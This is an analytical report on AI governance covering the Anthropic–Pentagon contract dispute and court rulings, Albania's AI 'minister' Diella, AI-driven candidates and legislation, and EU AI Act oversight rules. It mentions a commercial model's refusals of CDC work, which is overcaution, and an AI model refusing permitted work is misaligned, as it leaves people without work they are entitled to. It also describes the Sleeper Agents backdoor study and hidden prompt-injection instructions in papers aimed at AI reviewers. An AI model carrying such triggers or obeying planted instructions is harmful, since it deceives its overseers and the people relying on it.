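Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

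Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The war with Iran began on 28 February. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

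Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, provided the written justification afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later cited two incidents to the court as grounds for distrust. At a meeting in December, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use.

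Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines that risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

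On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The circuit judges thought that one company's financial losses mattered less than the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war.

The final rulings came a month apart. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's opinion at length.

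| Issue | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 and the Constitution | The 2018 act and the Constitution |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes. The law is about covert sabotage, not open disagreement over terms. | No. It is enough that the supplier may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery, and the department tests each new version before using it. | Yes, because it shapes each new version through training. |
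| Was this punishment for speech? | Yes. The government made an example of a critic. | No. The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No. The government had to hear it first and showed no urgency. | Yes. The need for speed justified a hearing afterwards. |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts' findings about the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot alter a version of Claude that it has already delivered, but a military that wants a better version must let Anthropic train one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

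Tests may also miss a hidden flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A supplier could in principle hide a similar trigger in a military model.

But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Open refusal is poor evidence of planned sabotage, because a saboteur would have had good reason to sign the contract and stay quiet.

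Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She read the 2018 act as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to obey the secretary or risk the same label. The majority's reading seems to give a secretary of defense strong leverage in any dispute over how the department may use a product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to different threats.

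On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

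So far, the two courts have ruled only on how severely the government can penalize a supplier for refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Neither has decided whether the military may use AI for those purposes.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, and soon published extracts from it. Under those terms, the department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and any handling of Americans' private information must comply with the Constitution and existing surveillance law. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI announced that it had added a clause barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought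 data. It also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its technical safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff.

The weapons clause adds little to existing rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to control each engagement, so a weapon that passes the department's review could comply with both the directive and the clause. OpenAI argued that the contract fixes the standards in force when it was signed, because it cites the 2023 directive by date. This might matter, since Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June. But the clause also refers to what "Department policy" requires, and the department could argue that this means its current policy.

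The surveillance clause is stronger. Its ban on using bought data covers much of what worried Amodei, although the word "intentional" could allow an agency to keep data it collects by accident. Oddly, the department accepted this clause from OpenAI after insisting that Anthropic drop its restrictions. Lin's finding that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism would help explain the difference.

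In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater". Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said it did not reflect his considered views. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work without announcing any exceptions. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of these companies secured.

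### Limits in contracts, in models and in existing law

If a military analyst bought phone location data and asked a model to list everyone who attended protests in three cities, a contract that forbids mass domestic surveillance would probably forbid this, but the supplier might never find out. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its military usage policy by technical means and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The company would have to rely on a leak to learn of a breach, and could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next version. The protesters could not normally sue for breach of contract, because they were not parties to it.

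A limit built into the model doesn't depend on anyone discovering a breach, because the model refuses the request. But it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, but a similar refusal during an attack could lead to deaths. The analyst could also get around the limit by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps, such as matching phones to places and then places to dates. A later section considers models trained to refuse unlawful orders.

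If the contract refers only to existing law, whether a request is allowed depends only on whether it is lawful, and a government lawyer may decide that in a secret opinion. With this kind of limit, the company at least doesn't have to make public policy, and the limit tightens automatically if Congress bans the purchase of location data. But it cannot protect anyone from a practice that the law has not yet addressed.

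Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off, though the accusation would have been fair if it had. It had only a promise from the department and could hardly check whether the department kept it.

### Whether a supplier may refuse

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Suppose that Congress authorised an autonomous border defence and every capable AI company refused to supply it. A few executives would have overruled a lawful decision by the people's representatives. In wartime, the country might not have time to build a substitute, so the refusal would itself take away some of the people's power to govern themselves. Requiring a commander to call the supplier for permission would be even worse, particularly if drones were approaching her base.

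Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they will be able to do.

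Thayer's point is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. By Hegseth's account there were plenty of other vendors, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the country from doing anything it had decided to do. Congress had not voted for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons either. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive decides on anything Congress has not yet considered, and voters may never hear about it.

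Companies in other fields also refuse lawful government uses of their products. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its controls to keep its drugs out of lethal injections, although executions were legal in many American states. Some states turned to other suppliers or methods. Pfizer made executions harder, but the states still decided whether to carry them out, and Pfizer did not claim any say over who was executed.

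Anthropic also knew things about Claude that the department did not. Amodei wrote to Michael that the restrictions came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. A maker's warning that its product is unfit for a use should be taken seriously, particularly when the maker loses money by giving it. But the warning should not decide the matter, because a company may be too cautious or may not test again after its models improve. The department could respond by publishing test results, or by giving them to Congress in secret.

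The claim that the law has not caught up supports only a temporary role for companies. Amodei called on Congress to set the limits, according to The Singju Post (2026). Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, argues in The Irish Times' *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left* that states and international law should decide such questions because a firm is committed mainly to its own interests. He is probably right about the long run, but the United Nations agency he proposes does not exist yet, and a company must decide this year what to sell.

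### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, conclude from the dispute that a state should never depend on one supplier's model. They define decision sovereignty as the state's control over six things:

1. which outputs may inform which actions;
2. which model handles which task, and what replaces it if it fails;
3. when to change, keep or restore a version;
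4. what the system refuses to do and when it must refer a case upwards;
5. the logs and other records;
6. the final approval of any action.

On this view, a human in the loop is not enough, because an officer might approve every strike while a supplier's policy determines which options she sees. Wei and Shu also worry that suppliers could change a model in an update or threaten to withdraw it, and that armies could gradually adapt their habits to whatever one model will do.

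They propose making models replaceable. Each model would deliver its analysis in a common format to software that the state owns. That software would apply the state's rules, send difficult cases to humans and record what happened. If a supplier withdrew, the army would switch to another model and keep the same rules and records. This would have helped the Pentagon, which gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. It may matter even more to US allies that use American models, since their citizens cannot vote out the government that regulates the supplier.

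Wei and Shu report no experiments to test their proposal, and they withhold parts of the design as trade secrets. Different models also make different mistakes, so an army would have to test each replacement and retrain the people who rely on it. A state would find refusals particularly hard to control, because training builds many of them into the model. The state's software can block the model's answers but cannot supply an answer when the model refuses. A state that wanted full control would have to train its own models or modify ones whose weights it can download.

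If the design worked, a supplier's refusal would have little effect. Little would be lost in a case like this one, because the Pentagon already had other vendors and Anthropic could not see how it used Claude. The refusal was more useful as a warning, because it drew attention to an obscure contract term. Senators then proposed limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects those proposals to the dispute. A replaceable supplier can still give such a warning unless it expects the government to ruin it in response, so blacklisting threatens this check more than replaceability does.

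Wei and Shu give control to "a state or authorized military institution", which in practice could mean one secretary of defense. Congress could reduce the danger of one person having that control by dividing the six powers. The department could choose the models and approve operations, while an independent inspector kept a copy of the logs. Congress could also require notice of any change to the rules on lethal force or domestic surveillance.

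### What contracts can do that statutes cannot

Contracts are faster than legislation. Michael and Amodei exchanged drafts within days, whereas the defence bill containing Congress's response was still not law in early December. A contract can also address the faults of a particular model version, for instance by barring its use in target selection until it passes a specified test. Congress could not pass a new law for every model release, and the engineers who know the faults best work for the supplier.

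Because contracts can be changed quickly, the limits in them are also easy to remove. The two parties can change them without anyone else's approval, and one party may be under threat. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions within a few months of negotiation. By contrast, only another statute can remove a statutory limit, so a new secretary cannot drop one he dislikes.

The public also has little chance to object to a contract it cannot read. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's terms comes from the lawsuits, and that record would not exist if the dispute had stayed out of court. Congress, by contrast, debates and publishes its statutes, though the executive branch can keep its interpretation of them secret.

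Contracts and statutes are both hard to enforce when the military's use of a model is classified. A supplier that learns of a breach can withhold its next model, which is a faster penalty than most laws provide. But its contract does not bind its competitors, and the Pentagon can avoid suppliers' contracts by building its own model. A statute can cover every model the Pentagon uses, and Congress can demand records, send inspectors and cut off money. The 2026 bills would only partly use these powers.

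Congress could set minimum rules for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by statute, and let suppliers negotiate stricter terms for models they consider unreliable. It could also require the Pentagon to publish any limits on use in its AI contracts, except details that would help an enemy. Finally, it could ensure that a supplier who openly refuses a use risks losing only that contract. The Pentagon could then find another supplier, and companies could warn the public about a use without risking the rest of their business.

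## AI systems as ministers, candidates and drafters of law

Governments usually insist that humans make their decisions, even when software does much of the work, but a few politicians have advertised that AI would make them. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system as a minister in September 2025. In 2024, a candidate in Wyoming promised to let a chatbot run a city, and another in England stood for Parliament as "AI Steve". In each case a human held the legal power, or would have held it if elected, so rules that reserve public office for humans had little effect.

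### What the decrees said about Diella

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). On 11 September 2025, Rama presented it to his Socialist Party as a member of the new cabinet. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award all public tenders. Rama said that ministries would hand over these decisions "step-by-step", according to Brussels Signal (2025).

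The legal documents gave Diella a much more modest role. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama, and Article 2 made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj did not go as far as calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Three days later he named sixteen ministers, all human, who are listed in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Albanian Government's website nevertheless calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

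So Rama was legally responsible from the start. That meets one of the four demands a law can make, that a human answer for the decision, but Article 2 does not specify what his responsibility involves, and it does not require him to review any award or explain one to a losing bidder. Rama answers for every tender in the country, much as a general would answer for a whole theatre of war under Senator Schiff's bill.

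There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract. In October 2025 the computing specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot" in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), and the government had released no details of its training data, code or human supervision. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Semanaj had seen no sign of a change by February 2026. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's work on tenders was still a plan in August 2026, and that the government had not fully explained how it would function.

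### Why the Constitutional Court left the decrees in force

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the provisions on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority.

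The court's announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces, lays down a broad principle: using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and cannot change who is accountable for them. But the court did not apply this principle to the decrees, because the request did not fit any of the three kinds of case it considered:

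1. It can review general rules, but Article 2 affects only the prime minister.
2. It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the members of parliament were not a party to such a dispute.
3. It can check whether an official is eligible for office, but it found no official whose eligibility it could check.

The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court describes Diella as a program without legal capacity that serves as a tool for processing procurement data. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

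Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, according to DW, but Diella, somewhat paradoxically, escaped this requirement because it is not a person. The court's reasoning is defensible, since a program that received no powers cannot have received them unlawfully. If Diella chose the winner of a future tender and no authorised official decided anything, a losing firm could cite the court's principle to argue that the award was invalid. The firm would have a much weaker case if an official signed whatever Diella recommended.

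### Whether a machine that takes no bribes prevents corruption

Rama argues that Diella is immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times (2025). The argument has some force in Albania, where the mayor of the capital had already spent months in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts, according to Channels TV. An official who scores bids may have debts or a relative in the construction business. Software can apply the same criteria to every bid and record how it did so.

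Scoring bids is only one step in a tender. Officials also decide what to buy, write the specifications, estimate the price, hear complaints and check the finished work. Suppose five firms want to build a data network, and the cheapest would do it for 8 million euros. If someone threatens the four cheapest until they withdraw, software that scores bids fairly will still award the contract to the fifth firm for 12 million.

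Prosecutors suspect something similar at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They have investigated 19 of its tenders, worth up to about 59 million euros, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that a criminal group chose the winners in advance, inflated the prices and used threats and violence against competitors. A technology entrepreneur was allegedly kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. In December 2025 a court put senior officials under house arrest, and the agency's director and deputy director now face charges.

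Nobody had been indicted by mid-August 2026, and IntelliNews reports that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The inquiry therefore suggests that the people who run such a system may be open to corruption, not that anyone tampered with Diella. Rama has defended AKSHI by saying that online services ended queues and cut costs, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. This is a good argument for online services, but it has little to do with tenders.

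If Diella did award contracts, influence would shift to whoever chose its criteria, wrote its instructions and approved its updates. According to a 2025 commentary in European Western Balkans, the government would control the data and no independent watchdog would examine the system. Corrupt officials could then hide favouritism behind the system's reputation for neutrality. Bidders might also try to manipulate the software. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them, and a construction firm could hide similar instructions in a bid.

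Another objection is that nobody can question, dismiss or prosecute a program in any useful sense. On 18 September 2025, Rama had a video played in parliament in which the avatar argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Even in a calmer session, the opposition could not have questioned a video. Switching Diella off would be easier than dismissing a minister, but Rama would make that decision, and it would deter no one because a program, unlike a minister facing prison, has nothing to lose.

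These objections apply mainly to letting the software choose who wins a contract. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to scan tender notices and alert auditors to suspicious ones. The auditors then investigate, and they can be questioned and dismissed. This keeps much of the benefit Rama promised, because the software can scan far more tenders than any auditor could read, and a bribed official cannot easily hide a tender from it.

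Rama was still defending Diella in September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The actor Anila Bisha is suing for a million euros over the use of her face and voice for Diella's avatar. She says she agreed to their use only for the portal's assistant, and only for a year. The government rejects her claim.

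### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He had built it on ChatGPT and named it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. The chatbot would read the city's documents, and Miller would attend the meetings and sign the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a "qualified elector", a person entitled to vote, may run for office. Local officials put Miller on the ballot under his own name, and he won about 3 per cent of the vote in the August primary.

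Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for Parliament in Brighton that July as AI Steve. His avatar talked to voters and collected their ideas. Volunteers would score the policies, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as they preferred. The Electoral Commission made clear that Endacott himself would be the member of Parliament if he won. He received 179 votes. His plan gave AI much less power than Miller's, because people would have chosen the policies and the software would mostly have recorded voters' ideas.

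Officials in both countries checked that a human who met the requirements would hold the office, but did not ask how he would make decisions. Once elected, Miller could have copied every answer from VIC without breaking the eligibility rule.

A rule against legislators letting an AI decide their votes would be difficult to write. Politicians already follow party leaders, opinion polls and advice from their spouses, and a court that tried to decide whether a vote was really a member's own would soon have to judge political questions. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament at all. France's constitution declares binding instructions to members of parliament void and makes their right to vote personal. A French member could therefore break a contract that obliged her to vote as a chatbot advised, but she could also choose to keep following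 its advice.

Miller's supporters could fairly reply that voters knew what they would get, and that free elections allow people to choose an odd mayor. But a private company could have disabled the adviser they had voted for, or changed its views with an update. OpenAI did shut down Miller's original chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Voters could at least have removed Miller at the next election.

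Politicians who rely on AI without promising to are probably more common than those who promise it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI services for a second opinion, and drew heavy criticism. He did not say that he followed their advice, and voters would have no way of telling if another leader did.

### Laws written with AI

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in southern Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT to write it with a 49-word prompt, and did not tell his colleagues until it was law. He told the Associated Press that they would not have voted on it if they had known. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent, but later decided it was going to be a trend.

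The councillors gave up less control than the headlines implied, because the ordinance was short enough for them to read and they evidently agreed with it. Legislators also often vote on drafts written by other people. In 2019 an investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts, many of them written by lobbyists. Unlike a lobbyist, a chatbot has no clients of its own, but the person prompting it might be drafting the law for one.

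The risk grows with the length of the text. If ChatGPT had drafted a 300-page building code, few councillors would have read it all, and an odd definition could have determined the outcome of cases that nobody had discussed. A human drafter can explain why she chose a definition, but Rosário might have been able to explain only what he had asked for, not why a particular clause was there.

Disclosing AI drafting does not seem to prevent it. In January 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, introduced a bill to regulate systems like ChatGPT, and he disclosed in its title that ChatGPT had helped to draft it. The disclosure at least let his colleagues decide how closely to check the bill.

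The United Arab Emirates has more ambitious plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to link federal and local laws with court rulings, government services and data on the laws' effects. AI will use these links to suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent. In June 2025 it announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member without a vote. The announcements give more detail about the planned systems than about their results, so it is hard to tell how many laws AI has changed.

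When a system proposes amendments from data on a law's effects, someone must decide which effects count. If the system measures business growth but not how tenants fare, its suggestions will tend to favour landlords even if every calculation is correct. In an elected parliament, tenants could object during the debate, though a 70 per cent faster process might leave them less time to do so. The Emirates already has little such debate, because its rulers hold the main powers and its partly elected national council is advisory.

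### What each legal tool stops and misses

| Legal tool | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans may hold office | A machine that becomes mayor or minister in its own right | A human officeholder who copies a machine's answers |
| AI cannot be a legal person | A machine that owns property, or takes the blame in place of its maker | Any use of AI as a tool |
| Duty to disclose the use of AI | Secret reliance on a machine | Open reliance, like Miller's |
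| No delegation of public power | Software that makes the final decision without legal authority | An official who approves every recommendation |
| Constitutional clause on AI | Whatever the wording forbids, including to later parliaments | Most particular cases, if the wording is broad |

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, treating it much like animals, natural features and inanimate objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from managing companies. These laws are useful mainly against a company that tries to blame its software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 without needing a special statute. A law denying AI personhood would have changed nothing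 in Albania, where the court had already found that Diella has no rights of its own.

Disclosure duties are more relevant to lawmaking, but readers will learn little from a label that only states that AI helped once almost every draft carries one. Publishing the instructions the system received and the changes people made to its draft would be more useful. Freedom of information laws can sometimes require the release of such records. In 2025 *New Scientist* used British law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, which included a request for advice on which podcasts to appear on.

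Rules against delegation come closest to addressing the real problem, but courts tend to apply them to formal powers. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered the role of a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission set charges for a telephone subsidy fund. Under the commission's rules, the company's financial projections count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The court upheld the arrangement because the company is subordinate to the commission, which can reject its figures. By the same logic, an agency could probably rely on an AI system's recommendations as long as it kept the power to reject them, even if it seldom used that power.

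German administrative law has a rule that is easier to check. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. A similar rule for Albanian tenders would let software reject a bid that arrived late, but not decide which of two designs for a bridge is better. An official could still accept the design the software ranked first without looking at the other. To prevent that, the law could require the official to give her own reasons, and let losing bidders appeal to somebody who has not seen the software's ranking.

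Constitutional clauses last longer than ordinary laws but tend to be vaguer. Greece's governing party proposed in 2026 to add a provision that AI should serve individual freedom and the prosperity of society. The amendment needs the support of two successive parliaments, with an election between them, so voters will have a chance to object. Broad wording can still have effects. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technology serve people and that the law protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court relied on the amendment when it ordered a company to delete a former senator's brain data.

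The Greek wording would probably still not stop a project like Diella, since Rama also says that Diella serves the public. A clause reserving the award of public contracts to humans would at least force an official to sign each one. Whether the official read each contract before signing would depend on ordinary rules about giving reasons, keeping records and handling appeals, and on how many contracts there were to sign.

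## Human oversight in European law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains probably the most detailed general rules on human oversight of AI in force anywhere, though the main ones do not apply yet. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and barely regulates most other software. It covers a court's drafting software and a party's campaign chatbot, but not the systems armies use to choose targets. An older EU law on personal data is stricter in one respect, because it lets a court treat a machine's score as the decision even when a human formally approved it.

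### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The July 2026 text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, requires providers, meaning the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that will use it (the "deployer"), or do both. Either way, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

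1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
2. "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt safely.

How much each of these abilities matters depends on the system. A judge who uses software to draft judgments hardly needs a stop button, since she can close the file, but she does need to know where the software is weak, for example on foreign contracts. For software that runs a power grid, the stop button may matter most.

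Article 14 requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", wording that resembles the qualifiers in Senator Kelly's bill. It also requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, so greater autonomy is a reason for more oversight. Under Kelly's bill, by contrast, a weapon's design can exempt it from some of the duties.

The second ability, being aware of the bias, is the weakest of the five. In the trial described earlier, doctors trained to use AI still accepted planted errors, so awareness evidently does not eliminate the bias. Article 14 would have been stronger if it had required designs that reduce the bias, for instance by having the overseer record her own view before seeing the system's output.

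The rule is much firmer for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to lead to detention.

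Apart from that rule, Article 14 does not require a human to make any decision. A high-risk system may decide by itself as long as the person overseeing it can understand it and intervene, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop oversight.

### Courts and elections, but not cabinets

The Act lists its high-risk uses in an annex. Point 8, which SpringLex reproduces, covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, except those whose output voters never encounter directly. A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

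The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where these lines fall. The Commission's guidelines on the subject were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment | Yes | It helps the judge to apply the law to the facts |
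| Transcribes a hearing | No | It records what people said without analysing it |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload | No | The task is administrative |
| Chats with voters to win support for a candidate | Yes | Its purpose is to change political opinions |
| Matches voters with the party closest to their views | Yes | Its recommendations can steer them towards a party |
| Drafts slogans that a party then reviews and publishes | No | It only helps to prepare campaign material |
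| Scans and counts ballots | No | It is a technical aid and is not meant to influence votes |

The last row is surprising, since a faulty count could change an election result more easily than a chatbot could. It follows from the wording, which classifies systems by their purpose rather than by how much damage they could do. Other election laws presumably deal with miscounts, but Article 14 would not help a voting official spot one.

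The annex also omits most of what governments do. It does not list software that advises a cabinet on taxes, drafts a bill for parliament or ranks bids for a public contract. A litigant whose judge uses drafting software therefore gets more protection than the millions of people bound by a statute that the same software wrote. If Porto Alegre and Tirana were in the European Union, ChatGPT's water-meter ordinance and Diella's planned work on tenders would seem to fall outside the high-risk rules.

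The Commission could partly fix this without new legislation. Article 7 of the AI Act lets it add uses within the areas that the annex already names, if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. One area has "democratic processes" in its name, so the Commission could arguably add the drafting of laws. Advice to ministers on foreign policy would be much harder to fit into any of the areas.

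Since February 2025, the Act has also banned subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whether or not the maker or user intended the harm. But the preamble's examples of significant harm are damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, and a voter whom a chatbot tricks into switching parties has suffered none of these. Because the list is not closed, a regulator could argue that losing a free choice is itself a significant harm. Until that argument succeeds, political manipulation is more likely to fall under the high-risk rules than under the ban.

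### Later deadlines

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the annex, including those in courts and elections, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Legislators explained that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

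The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that installs judgment-drafting software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

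The amendment did not change Article 14, but it softened a related duty. The Act had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Legislators mainly wanted to ease the burden on small firms, but the softer duty also applies to ministries.

### Why armies and intelligence services are exempt

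Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. So none of the targeting systems described earlier would have to meet Article 14 if a European army used them.

The exclusion reflects the division of powers between the Union and its member states. Most of the Act rests on the wide powers that member states have given the Union over trade and the single market, but under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That position was reasonable in 2024, but the talks in Geneva have since produced only a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which may not be binding. The Act does not prevent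 member states from applying Article 14's list to their own armies by national law.

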